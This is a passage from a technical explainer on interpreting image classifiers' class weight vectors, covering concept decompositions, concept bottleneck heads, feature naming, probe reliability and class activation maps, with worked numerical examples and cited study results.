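Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, applied the idea to image classifiers in four steps:

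1. They took object and part concepts from Broden, a dataset in which every concept comes with an outline of the pixels it covers. After dropping concepts with fewer than 10 images, they had 660 concepts and about 30,000 images.
2. They trained a probe for each concept. The networks compute features at each position of a coarse grid and average them to get h, and the probe predicts from the features at one position whether the concept is there. Training used 20 negative examples for each positive one and five rounds of searching for negatives that the probe found hard.
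3. They subtracted a mean from each probe's weights and rescaled the result to length 1, because the original length depends on the training conditions.
4. For each class, they added concepts one at a time. At each step they tried every remaining concept, refitted all the coefficients by least squares, and kept the concept that left the shortest residual.

Zhou and colleagues required all coefficients to be positive, reasoning that people understand "sofa" more easily than "not sofa". They also kept the number of concepts small for readability.

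For an image that a network labelled "living room", wall contributed 24.8% of the score, sofa 9.3% and table 6.25%. The residual contributed 40.2%, and smaller concepts made up the rest. These percentages are shares of one image's score, not of the weight vector. A concept's contribution is its coefficient times the average response of its probe over the image, so wall may rank first among the concepts partly because walls fill so much of the picture.

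For "topiary garden", hedge contributed 20.99% and the residual 45.97%. Six other concepts, including tail and sheep, contributed between 3% and 8% each. Gardeners often clip topiary into animal shapes, which could explain tail and sheep.

The coefficients describe a class without reference to any image. For "shoe shop", all the networks had a large coefficient on shoe, but they differed on the rest. VGG16 also used boot and price tag, while AlexNet, an older network, used glass and check-in desk. Some contributions look like errors. In VGG16, airplane contributed to a correct prediction of "crosswalk", and sofa to a correct prediction of "market".

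### Do people find the decompositions convincing?

Zhou and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare two explanations of the same prediction by the same network, with 200 comparisons for each network and pair of methods. On average, the workers found the decompositions more reasonable than either heat maps alone or a method that names individual features. One worker preferred a decomposition because it "Explains more items that are usually in a locker room".

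That comment points to a weakness of the test. The workers judged whether the concepts suit the class, so they would give an accurate explanation a worse rating if the network relied on something unsuitable.

In a second experiment, workers compared the explanations of two networks that had made the same prediction for the same image. They tended to find ResNet50's explanations more reasonable than those of AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18, which are less accurate. They rated two versions of ResNet50, one a mirror image of the other, as about equal. The workers would probably not have preferred ResNet50's explanations to those of the less accurate networks if the concept names had nothing to do with the networks.

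However, the probes also work better on better networks. Their mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 for how well they pick out the right locations, was 0.625 on AlexNet and 0.804 on ResNet50. So AlexNet's concepts may have looked odd because its probes were worse, regardless of what its class weight vectors encode. Probe quality explains less of the difference between ResNet50 and ResNet18, because ResNet18's probes scored 0.784, close to ResNet50's.

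### Two concepts that overlap

Leashes and collars usually appear together, so their probes are likely to have similar weights. Suppose that there are two features, and that the concept vectors are (1, 0) for leash and (0.96, 0.28) for collar. Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.96. Three similar weight vectors for "dog" then have very different decompositions:

| w_dog | Leash coefficient | Collar coefficient |
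|---|---|---|
| (1.96, 0) | 1.96 | 0 |
| (1.96, 0.28) | 1 | 1 |
| (1.96, 0.56) | 0.04 | 2 |

Each row differs from the next by 0.28 in one entry, about 14% of the vector's length. This changes the leash coefficient from nearly 2 to 1, or from 1 to almost 0. All three decompositions are exact, so the residual is zero each time and can't be used to detect this sensitivity. A small change in the collar probe would have a similar effect, and retraining a probe can easily change its weights by that much.

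Adding concepts one at a time makes this worse. In the middle row, leash alone and collar alone fit w_dog equally well, each leaving a residual only 14% as long as w_dog. A procedure that stops after one concept would return only one of them, and even slight noise would determine which. It is safer to add up the coefficients of concepts that overlap this much and claim only that the class responds to "leash or collar".

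### A concept that counts against the class

The ban on negative coefficients causes a different problem. Let the concept vectors be (1, 0) for fur and (0.6, 0.8) for wolf, and suppose that the classifier recognises dogs by their fur and subtracts evidence of wolves:

w_dog = 2 · fur − 1 · wolf = (1.4, −0.8)

If coefficients can't be negative, the best fit gives fur 1.4 and wolf 0. The residual is (0, −0.8), which is 50% of the length of w_dog. "Fur" and "wolf" describe the vector perfectly when wolf can be subtracted, but someone who saw only this result would think that half of the vector has no name. The fur coefficient is also too low, because fur and wolf overlap and lowering it partly compensates for the missing subtraction.

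Such cases are probably common, because training subtracts features of similar animals from the "dog" row. A decomposition with only positive coefficients can't represent this subtraction, however good its concept vectors are.

Negative contributions also make percentages hard to interpret. If the fur and wolf probes both respond with 1 to an image, the dog logit is 2 − 1 = 1. The positive decomposition splits it into 1.4 from fur and −0.4 from the residual, which are 140% and −40% of the logit.

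### What a large residual means

Zhou and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9% for scenes on ResNet50 and conclude that most of the network's behaviour lies outside the 660 concepts. They don't define the percentage. If it is the length of r divided by the length of w_k, the residual has 0.659² = 43% of the squared length, and the named concepts account for the other 57%.

It is tempting to treat the residual as the class itself, the "dogness" that remains after we subtract fur and leashes. But at least four things can end up there:

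- evidence for the class that has no name, such as the exact proportions of a muzzle
- context that is missing from the list
- concepts that count against the class
- any vector that all the rows share, unless we first subtract the average row

Zhou and colleagues point out that even a huge list of concepts might leave a residual, because a network can use visual features that correspond to no human concept.

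When the residual is large, a concept's absence from the decomposition therefore doesn't show that it is absent from the weight vector. Even if "leash" is among the candidate concepts, the search may have stopped early or chosen "collar" instead. The dot product of the residual with the leash vector is a simple check. If it is clearly positive, adding "leash" would have shortened the residual.

A small residual can be uninformative too. ResNet18 has 512 features, fewer than the 660 concepts. If the concept vectors point in enough different directions, a weighted sum of them with unrestricted coefficients can reproduce any weight vector exactly, including a random one. The test is informative because it allows only a few positive coefficients. If the 660 vectors were random, the best seven would account for only about a tenth of the squared length of a 512-entry weight vector. A decomposition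 that does much better than this reflects a real relation between the class and the concepts.

The size of the residual also depends on how the features are scaled. A residual of zero stays zero, because rescaling the features changes w_k and the concept vectors in the same way. If the residual is large, rescaling may change which set of concepts leaves the shortest residual.

The examples from Zhou and colleagues are scenes, which are an easier case than objects. A living room consists of walls, sofas and tables, so a list of objects and parts contains most of what makes an image a living room, and it makes little sense to call a sofa context. Broden does include dogs and their parts, but wolves also have heads, legs and tails, and the two animals differ mostly in shapes and proportions that have no names. A breed such as "toy poodle" might decompose into "dog" and a large residual that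 holds everything distinctive of the breed. If a scene classifier has a mean residual of 65.9%, we should expect the residuals of object classes to be at least as large with the same list.

### Heads that use only named concepts

Engineers can train a new head on named concepts rather than decompose an existing one. In a concept bottleneck model, the network computes a score for each concept, and the linear head receives only these scores. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) built such heads for existing networks without labelled examples of the concepts.

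They asked GPT-3, a language model, for the features most important for recognising each class, the things people commonly see around it, and its broader categories. They deleted near-duplicates and concepts too similar to a class name, since explaining "cat" by "cat" would be pointless. For each remaining concept, they fitted a direction in feature space whose output followed CLIP's scores for how well images matched the concept's name, and dropped the concepts for which the match was poor. They then trained a head on the concept scores with a penalty that left each class with 25 to 35 non-zero weights.

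The concept scores are linear in h, so such a head is also a linear classifier on the original features. Its weight vector for a class is exactly a sum of concept vectors, and the residual is zero by design. Any loss from leaving out unnamed features shows up as lower accuracy instead:

| Head | ImageNet | Places365 (scenes) | CUB (200 bird species) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 48.56% | 76.70% |
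| Few weights per class, unnamed features | 74.35% | 38.46% | 75.96% |
| Few weights per class, named concepts | 71.95% | 43.68% | 74.31% |

On ImageNet, limiting the number of weights lowers accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and limiting the head to named concepts lowers it by another 2.4. The bird result is the most relevant to object classes. The head used only 211 concepts, all from the question about important features, and its accuracy still came within 2.4 points of the ordinary head's. So telling similar animals apart doesn't seem to require a large unnamed component, at least if each concept vector contains only the concept it is named for.

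The ImageNet result is weaker evidence because the 4,505 concepts outnumber ResNet-50's 2,048 features by more than two to one. With so many directions to choose from, one may be useful even if its name doesn't fit.

These heads also have negative weights, so they can show which concepts count against a class. For example, the absence of "a rosy breast" counted in favour of "red-headed woodpecker". "Citrus fruit" had large weights for both orange and lemon, while orange colours counted in favour of orange, and yellow colours and limes in favour of lemon. This is the pattern the earlier sections predict for similar classes.

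Oikarinen and colleagues also used the names to correct mistakes. They changed 10 of the ImageNet head's 4.5 million weights, for instance increasing the weight of "a green color" for grasshopper and reducing it for cricket. The changes corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong. This suggests the names are accurate enough to predict what a weight does, although the gain is small and the researchers picked the weights by hand.

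A bottleneck head can show that a classifier could work without using leashes, but not whether the original classifier uses them, because the two heads may reach similar accuracy with different concepts. The penalty also tends to keep only one of several overlapping concepts, so a leash weight of zero may mean only that the penalty kept "collar" instead.

### Naming the features one by one

Another approach keeps the original weights and names each entry of the feature vector. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) did this for ResNet-50 in *CLIP-Dissect*. For each feature, they found the common English word that CLIP matched best to the images that activate it, then used a text model to measure how similar that word was in meaning to the class names.

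For the three largest weights in the head, the feature and the class were nearly the same concept. But over all two million weights, the correlation between the size of a weight and the similarity in meaning between its feature and class was 0.120. For the largest 50,000, an average of 50 per class, it was 0.258. These correlations account for 1.4% and 6.7% of the variation, respectively. The probability of a correlation of 0.120 arising by chance is practically zero, but with two million weights that would also be true of a much weaker one.

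Oikarinen and Weng had expected a weaker link, since each class has 2,048 weights and no single one needs to matter much. The correlation is still weak, which is more relevant to what else a weight vector encodes, but the weakness has several possible causes. Large weights on context would lower the correlation, because "snow" is not close in meaning to "ski", and so would weights that cancel noise in other features. Wrong names would also lower it, and in a separate check of 500 randomly chosen features, the names were a good match for only 65.5%.

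A single word may also not fully describe a feature. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng report that a feature's strongest activations account for only a very small part of its effect, and that the images that activate it more weakly are often quite different. They therefore describe each feature as a weighted sum of concepts. If leashes weakly activate a "dog" feature, for example, a large weight on that feature could let leashes raise the class's score too.

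*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) trained a linear ImageNet classifier on CLIP's features, with a penalty that left an average of three features per class, few enough to inspect every weight. The correct class was among the classifier's top five guesses for 56.4% of images, which is poor but surprisingly good for three features. Many of the features stood for broad categories. A dog feature supported Siberian husky, papillon and border collie, and a string instrument feature supported violin and banjo. Another group of classes had only water in common.

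The class "piggy bank" illustrates the problem with context. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, describes a "finance" feature that responds to both piggy banks and the text "$$$". Activating this feature can make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports a larger test with an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's features. Writing dollar signs over about 7% of an image's pixels changed the prediction to "piggy bank" for 36.4% of images, and writing "trash" changed it to "waste container" for 95.4%.

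The weights would probably show a sensible link between the piggy bank class and a piggy bank feature. But that feature also responds to dollar signs, since it doesn't distinguish a ceramic pig from other symbols of money. With only three features per class, the head has little chance of correcting this.

### Dictionaries and the price of a tidy explanation

A fixed list can only find what is on it. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning the directions from data: they approximate each feature vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary,

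h ≈ a_1 d_1 + … + a_m d_m

with most of the a_j equal to zero. Researchers name the directions d_j afterwards by looking at the images that activate them. The logit then splits into terms a_j (w_k · d_j), so w_dog · d_j is the change in the dog logit when entry j increases by 1. Unlike a probe's weight vector, d_j is a direction in which the features change, so it is the right kind of vector for this dot product.

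The directions are not very reliable, though. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) cites findings that training on similar datasets can produce entirely different dictionaries. It also cites cases in which an entry for a general concept fails to activate because an entry for a narrower one activates instead. For example, an entry for "leash" might not activate on images of dog leashes if the dictionary has a separate entry for those.

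Gentile and colleagues use a large list of concepts instead and decompose weights directly, without images. Their targets are not class weight vectors but directions inside CLIP's attention heads, the components that move information between parts of an image. They describe each direction as a sum of a few concept names with non-negative coefficients, as Zhou and colleagues did, but they change the rule for picking the next concept. Its score is

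match with the residual + λ · average similarity to the concepts already picked

With λ = 0, the rule considers only how well a concept fits what is left. Larger values favour concepts that belong together.

In tests, the rule with λ = 0 reproduced the directions well but often gave an incoherent set of concepts. Listing the closest concepts gave a coherent set but a poor reconstruction. Values of λ between 0.2 and 0.4 gave results between these two, and one typical set was "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "catalina island". No rule reproduced every direction perfectly, even with 50 concepts. Yet replacing the directions in CLIP's last layer with their reconstructions hardly changed its accuracy on several datasets, so the part of each direction that the concepts missed mattered little for those tasks.

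Applied to a class weight vector, a preference for coherence would bias the answer to the question of leashes. Suppose that the decomposition of "dog" already contains "dog" and "fur", that λ is 0.3, and that two candidates remain:

| Candidate | Match with residual | Average similarity to "dog" and "fur" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| leash | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| puppy | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The rule picks "puppy", although "leash" fits the residual better. Context differs in meaning from the class almost by definition, so a rule like this tends to understate how much context a weight vector encodes. Setting λ to zero is better for finding context, but it produces a less tidy list.

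Gentile and colleagues did find context in the attention heads. They removed the directions whose concepts described backgrounds and tested CLIP on Waterbirds. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7%, and from 47.9% to 70.6% on the worst combination of bird and background. Removing the same number of random directions lowered both figures slightly, so the directions chosen by concept do carry background information. The improvement came entirely from the features, because CLIP computes its class weight vectors from the class names and the edit left those vectors unchanged.

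## How far the concept vectors themselves can be trusted

A decomposition of "dog" into leash, fur and grass is only as reliable as the vectors used for those concepts, which researchers usually get from probes. Kumar and colleagues' proof suggests that a leash probe will usually give dog features some weight too, but only experiments can show how much.

### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested whether a probe can succeed without any examples of its concept. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and took features from a block near the end of the network, slightly before the final feature vector. From Broden, the dataset of outlined concepts, they chose 148 objects, such as horses, cars and buildings. For each object, they followed the same steps:

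1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run this probe on more images without a horse until it has wrongly labelled 50 of them "horse".
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from the 50 horse-free images of the first step.
4. Test both probes on 100 new images with a horse and 100 without.

The ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average. The second probes, which were trained without any horse in the data, were right 74% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The mean cosine between the two weight vectors was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary probes for sink and toilet, two objects found in the same room.

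The accuracy figures show that a probe can do well on a test for horses without ever having been given an image of one. So high accuracy can't establish that a concept vector represents its concept, although many researchers use it for that. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also conclude that a significant part of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for the experiment's results.

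The first probe selects the false positives, so they are bound to share whatever it detects. Suppose the network has a single horse feature, whose value is 1 when a horse is present and 0 when it is not, plus random noise. Suppose also that the first probe uses only this feature, with a threshold of 0.5. If the noise limits the probe's accuracy to 81%, the feature averages 0.81 among the false positives. The second probe then uses the horse feature too, and with a threshold halfway between its two groups, its accuracy is also about 81%. The two vectors have a cosine of 1, although neither probe uses context.

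In a real network, the noise would include look-alikes, such as cows that partly activate a horse feature. The false positives suggest that both look-alikes and context matter. The false positives for "dog" seem to share the features of living animals, while those for "car" show roads and buildings.

The cosine may also be high because both probes have the same 50 negative images. Suppose that a probe's vector is simply the average of its positives minus the average of its negatives, and that all three groups are random samples from the same collection, so there is nothing to learn. Measured from the collection's mean, the averages p (first positives), f (false positives) and n (negatives) all have about the same length L and are nearly at right angles. Then

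(p − n) · (f − n) ≈ n · n = L²

and each difference has a squared length of about 2L², so the cosine is about 0.5. Logistic regression, which the experiment used, doesn't compute exactly this difference. But the layer has about 100,000 features at the usual image size, and with only 100 training images, chance peculiarities of the shared negatives could raise the cosine considerably. If the sink and toilet probes had different negatives, their 0.44 is not a fair comparison. Shared negatives can't explain the 74% accuracy, however, because their peculiarities don't help on new images.

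We also don't know how high the cosine could have been. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed concept vectors in language models for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception, as differences of means over stories about each. With eight stories on each side, the vectors ranked a random positive story above a random negative one 81% to 93% of the time. But two vectors for the same concept, computed from separate sets of stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, that cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93.

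A vector can therefore classify well even when much of its direction is an accident of the sample. The horse experiment lacks a comparison with an ordinary probe trained on 50 other horse images and the same negatives. If the cosine between that probe and the original horse probe were 0.65, the 0.62 measured for the false-positive probe would mean that the false positives reproduce nearly everything in the horse vector that is stable across samples. If the cosine were 0.95, the false-positive probe would be missing much of the horse vector.

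The cosines between different ordinary probes are better evidence that probes encode context, because no probe was used to select the training images. The most similar pair was countertop and toilet, at 0.54, followed by towel and toilet, at 0.50. These objects look little alike but often share a room. The sky probe had a cosine of −0.37 with the toilet probe and −0.36 with the countertop probe, as expected if all three respond to whether a scene is indoors.

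### Where in the image a probe's score comes from

To see what their probes responded to, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues split each probe's score over the positions of the feature grid. If h(i) is the list of features at position i, v(i) the probe's weights there, b its bias and P the number of positions, the contribution of position i is

v(i) · h(i) + b/P

and the contributions add up to the score. They enlarge this grid to the size of the image and show its positive values as a heat map.

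For example, on a grid of four positions, a leash probe with a bias of −2 might give dot products of 2.0 on the leash, 1.5 on the dog, and 0.3 and 0.2 on the grass. Each position gets a quarter of the bias, so the contributions are 1.5, 1.0, −0.2 and −0.3, which sum to the score of 2.0. The leash accounts for 1.5 of the 2.5 in positive contributions, or 60%.

On photographs of cars, the ordinary probe's contributions came mostly from the lower parts of the car and the road. For buildings, they often came from an upper corner of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor photograph. Oddly, only the corner stood out, not the whole sky. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the network can detect the edge of the image from the padding that its layers add there.

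The maps have limited precision because each position in a late layer also takes in much of the surrounding image. A patch of road may be bright on the map because of the car next to it.

The researchers then compared several probe designs. A pooled probe has the same weights at every position, which amounts to training on features summed over the grid, much like the final feature vector of a ResNet. A segmentation probe learns weights whose map matches the outline of the object. A mixed probe averages the vectors of an ordinary probe and a segmentation probe. The table compares the pooled versions with the ordinary unpooled probe. For the third column, they replaced the background of each test image with a random image that lacks the concept.

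| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Positive contributions inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, not pooled | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference of means | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Segmentation | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Mixed | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

With new backgrounds, the pooled ordinary probe's accuracy falls by 28 percentage points, to near chance. Some of this loss may occur because cutting an object out and pasting it elsewhere confuses the network. Even the segmentation probe reaches only 61% on this kind of image. But the segmentation probe loses just 12 points, so the ordinary probe probably depends more on the background.

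The last column is useful mainly for ranking the probes, because a map spread evenly over the image would score the share of the image that the object covers, which is only a few percent for some objects. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also measured how little a probe's score changes when they flip an image, add noise or replace the background. On this measure, all the designs scored above 0.9 out of 1, but a random direction among 100,000 features would score above 0.99.

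Although the difference of means did better than probe weights in Pahde and colleagues' tests with controlled concepts, it does worst with new backgrounds, perhaps because ordinary photographs of horses also contain fields. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the average keeps almost all of the grass, whereas a classifier can adjust its weights to the exception. Consistent with this, ordinary probes became more accurate as the number of images per group rose to 250, but differences of means did not.

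The vectors still contain real information about dogs, mixed with other content in proportions that the accuracy doesn't measure. Moving the features along the vector for "dog" raised the scores of ImageNet's dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. Pooling also made the vector more specific, reducing its effects on related animals such as primates.

### How the labels shape the vector

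The extra content in a concept vector depends partly on whether the labels apply to whole images or to outlined regions. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, trained both kinds of probe on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, using Broden. One kind predicted whether a concept appeared anywhere in the image, and the other predicted which positions it covered. They then listed the concepts whose vectors had the highest cosines with each other:

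| Concept | Nearest with region labels | Nearest with image labels |
|---|---|---|
| dog | cat (0.81), horse (0.73), muzzle (0.73) | muzzle (0.73), paw (0.65), tail (0.52) |
| wheel | bicycle (0.86), motorbike (0.66), carriage (0.54) | headlight (0.66), car (0.53), bicycle (0.52) |
| bedroom | no region labels | headboard (0.90), bed (0.85), pillow (0.84) |

An image-level probe for "muzzle" learns nearly the same task as one for "dog", because most images with one label also have the other, and the labels don't indicate which part of the image the word refers to. The problem is even clearer with headboards and bedrooms. If such a probe showed a large "headboard" component in a bedroom class's weight vector, we couldn't tell whether the class responded to headboards or to bedrooms in general.

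Region labels reduce this problem, because the rest of the dog then counts as a negative example for "muzzle". But they seem to encourage confusion between look-alikes. The negative examples for a "dog" region probe are mostly floors, grass and other surroundings, with few cats, so general animal features are enough to separate dogs from most of them.

The region and image probes differed in their inputs as well as their labels. The region probes used only whether each feature was in the top 0.5% of its values, while the image probes used the averages of the original features. This difference in inputs could explain some of the difference in neighbours.

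Region labels are the better choice for the leash question, where the main risk is that the leash vector also encodes dogs. The main risk for the wolf vector is that it responds to any furry animal, and region labels could increase that risk. Zhou and colleagues used region labels in their decomposition and also searched for negative examples that the probe had difficulty classifying, which addresses both risks to some extent.

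### Finding out what a probe relies on

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on language models for 113 tasks, including telling human writing from text by ChatGPT. They used a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary of directions, to look for the cues behind the probes' scores. One dictionary entry, active mostly on full stops and other punctuation, ranked a random AI text and a random human text correctly 82% of the time. The probes read only the features at the end of each text, where AI texts in this dataset more often had a full stop and human texts a space.

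An ordinary probe had the same flaw. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran it on 2.8 million tokens (words and word fragments) of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. This check needs no dictionary and would be easy to repeat for images, by running the leash probe on a large and varied collection and seeing whether leashes or dogs score highest. A dictionary's advantage is that it separates several cues that one probe combines.

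A vector can also be too narrow. In a task about the phrase "living room", the best dictionary entry ranked English examples correctly 99% of the time but French translations only 64% of the time. The entry detected the English words, so removing unrelated cues couldn't have fixed the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues found that, across the tasks they examined, removing entries that seemed irrelevant recovered only a small part of the performance the probes had lost on altered data.

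Circuit tracing identifies the features that produce a probe's score. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, replaced parts of a language model's computation with sparse features, then traced which of these contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the model's next-token prediction. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off the features that contributed only to the probe's score lowered its mean from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Switching off the features that contributed only to the prediction changed the predicted token for every prompt but lowered the probe's score by only 0.7.

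These results show that a probe can detect a concept from features that barely affect the output. This was less true for truthfulness, where switching off the features the probe uses changed the next token for 25% of prompts.

Palit and colleagues could also predict a probe's accuracy from the shape of the traced network, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across layers and concepts. But the false-positive experiment showed that a probe's accuracy is an unreliable guide to what it detects. Someone still has to examine the features that feed a toxicity probe to find out whether it detects toxicity, and the same would be true of a leash probe.

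### What happens when the cue changes

Changing a suspected cue and testing the probe again is a more direct check. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict how well a person writes a foreign language, using essays in seven languages from nine collections. Each collection had its own topics and mix of skill levels. On new essays from the same collections, the probes' agreement with human ratings averaged 0.587, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On a collection they had not trained on, it averaged 0.379. Their lead over a baseline that used only the lengths of essays, sentences and words shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

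Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned the peculiarities of each collection. This is likely, but a new collection also has new raters, who may apply different standards. If they do, even a probe that measured ability perfectly would agree somewhat less with the ratings.

Other probes pass the test. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) asked whether vectors for grammatical sentences merely detect probable ones, since ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable. They reversed this link in the training data by choosing grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. Accuracy should have collapsed if the vectors had relied on probability, but the largest drop across 25 models was 3.2 percentage points.

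The grammar vectors still encoded some content besides grammar. They succeeded on about 11% of tests of other properties, such as whether a sentence is plausible, compared with 56% of tests of other grammatical rules. Li and Kim therefore describe the vectors as a mixture in which grammar dominates. Their reversal is especially convincing because it changes one suspected cue and keeps the task the same. The equivalent for a leash probe would be to train it on leashes without dogs and dogs without leashes, then test it on ordinary photographs.

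### Controls for a leash probe

Choosing the negatives well may do more for a concept vector than changing the type of probe. Suppose that 90% of the images with a leash also contain a dog, and that the features for leash and dog are each 1 when present and 0 when absent. The difference of means then depends on how many of the negatives contain dogs. The last column gives its dot product with a class weight vector that has a weight of 1 on the dog feature and 0 on the leash feature:

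| Negatives that contain a dog | Leash vector (leash, dog) | Dot product with "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (1, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| 50% | (1, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| 90% | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 100% | (1, −0.1) | −0.1 |

The correct answer is zero, because the leash feature has zero weight in the "dog" class. We get zero only when dogs are as common among the negatives as among the positives. Adding hard negatives, which are images that the probe mistakes for the concept, moves the vector in the right direction, but adding too many overcorrects. Someone reading the last row would wrongly conclude that leashes count slightly against "dog".

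Balancing has to cover everything relevant that tends to appear with leashes, including pavements, parks and people's hands. Matched pairs do this without anyone having to list those things. Scherbakov and colleagues had a language model write a shared setting and then two stories from it, one for a concept and one for its opposite. The equivalent for leashes is two versions of the same photograph, one with the leash and one with it removed. A classifier trained on such pairs may still give dog features some weight, but averaging the differences within pairs cancels whatever the two versions share.

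The test images need similar care, because a probe could benefit from recognising a scene from its training data. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) describes a probe for the relation between a worker and an excavator, trained on 355 pairs of controlled images. Both images of a pair always went into the same part of the data, so the probe was never tested on a scene from its training images.

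Random-label baselines test whether a probe's accuracy could be due to chance. With 100 images and 100,000 features, a probe can separate any two groups perfectly, so its training accuracy is uninformative. Shuffling the labels and retraining many times shows what accuracy to expect on new data by chance. Li and Kim counted a vector as successful only if it was significantly more accurate than its shuffled versions and beat them by at least five percentage points. A probe that relies on context also passes, because context is a real signal. The horse probes trained on false positives, with 74% accuracy, would probably pass easily.

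Probing a second network can show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the inputs rather than the network under study. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a probe that used the internal states of a 70-billion-parameter language model to predict which prompts would produce an unusual kind of response. Its accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes, was 87%, higher than that of all 200 shuffled versions. A probe on a small model that never gave such responses reached 72%, because the prompts differed in how ambiguous they were. Only the remaining 15 points could reflect something specific to the larger model, and some of those may arise because it represents the prompts in more detail.

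Shuffled labels also provide a baseline for a concept vector's dot product with a class weight vector. If "leash" vectors trained on shuffled labels often have dot products with the "dog" weight vector as large as the real "leash" vector's, the result could be chance. If they don't, the next comparison is with vectors for other things that often appear with dogs, such as "tennis ball" and "park". If all three concepts give similar values, the most likely explanation is that each concept vector partly encodes dogs.

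## Attributing a class score to regions of the image

We can learn about "dog" from a leash vector only if the vector represents leashes and little else. Researchers can avoid concept vectors by dividing the dog score among the regions of a photograph and checking how much of it is assigned to the leash. This division is exact for many networks.

### Class activation mapping

In many networks, h is the average of the feature vectors h(i) at the N locations of a coarse grid, often 7 by 7. Engineers call this step global average pooling. The dot product with an average is the average of the dot products, so

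z_k = (1/N) Σ_i w_k · h(i) + b_k

The logit is exactly the sum of the bias and a contribution of w_k · h(i)/N from each location i. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues named the heat map of these contributions a class activation map in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). They sum over locations instead of averaging and leave out the bias.

Take the "dog" weights from the opening section (3 for dog evidence, 2 for fur and 1 for leash), add a bias of 0.25, and suppose that a photograph has four locations:

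| Location | Dog evidence, fur, leash | w_dog · h(i) | Contribution to "dog" | Contribution to "dog" minus "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| head | 2, 1, 0 | 8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| body | 1, 2, 0 | 7 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| leash | 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| grass | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the bias, the logit is 5. The dog contributes 3.75 and the leash 1. The last column uses the difference between the dog and cat weights, (3, 0, 1). In that column, the leash contributes more than the dog's body, because fur doesn't distinguish dogs from cats. A heat map for "dog" alone would understate how much the leash matters to the choice between dog and cat.

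Zhou, Khosla and colleagues' maps for "briard" (a breed of dog) and "hen" were brightest on the animal's head, and those for "barbell" were brightest on the plates. They also used the maps to draw boxes around objects. Their best network failed to name and locate the object within five guesses on 37.1% of ImageNet test images, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained on hand-drawn boxes. These results are good evidence that the highest contributions usually come from the object.

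It is weaker evidence about context, because their basic procedure for drawing a box discards every location below 20% of the map's maximum and keeps only the largest connected region. Suppose w_k · h(i) is 10 at each of nine locations on a dog and 1.5 at each of the other forty. The box would fit the dog perfectly, although the background contributes 60 of the total of 150, or 40%.

### Heat on the leash and heat from the leash

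The features at a location reflect more than the pixels there. This is the main objection to these maps, and it also applies to the probe maps in the previous section. The receptive field, the part of the image that can affect a location, grows with each convolutional layer. By the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-50, it is more than 400 pixels wide, wider than the usual 224-pixel input. Vision transformers mix information from the whole image through attention. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) divides class activation maps further into one map per concept, and notes that showing such maps on the image assumes that feature locations correspond to image locations.

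Three networks show what can go wrong without that correspondence:

| What the network does | Head | Body | Leash | Grass | Change in logit if the leash is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leash feature fires at the leash | 2 | 1.75 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A leash raises dog evidence at the head | 3 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Dog evidence spreads from the dog to the leash's location | 2 | 1.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

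If a leash raises the dog evidence at the dog's head, the map highlights only the dog, even though the score depends on the leash. If dog evidence instead spreads to where the leash is, the map highlights the leash even though it doesn't affect the score. This second map is identical to the one produced by a network that has a real leash feature.

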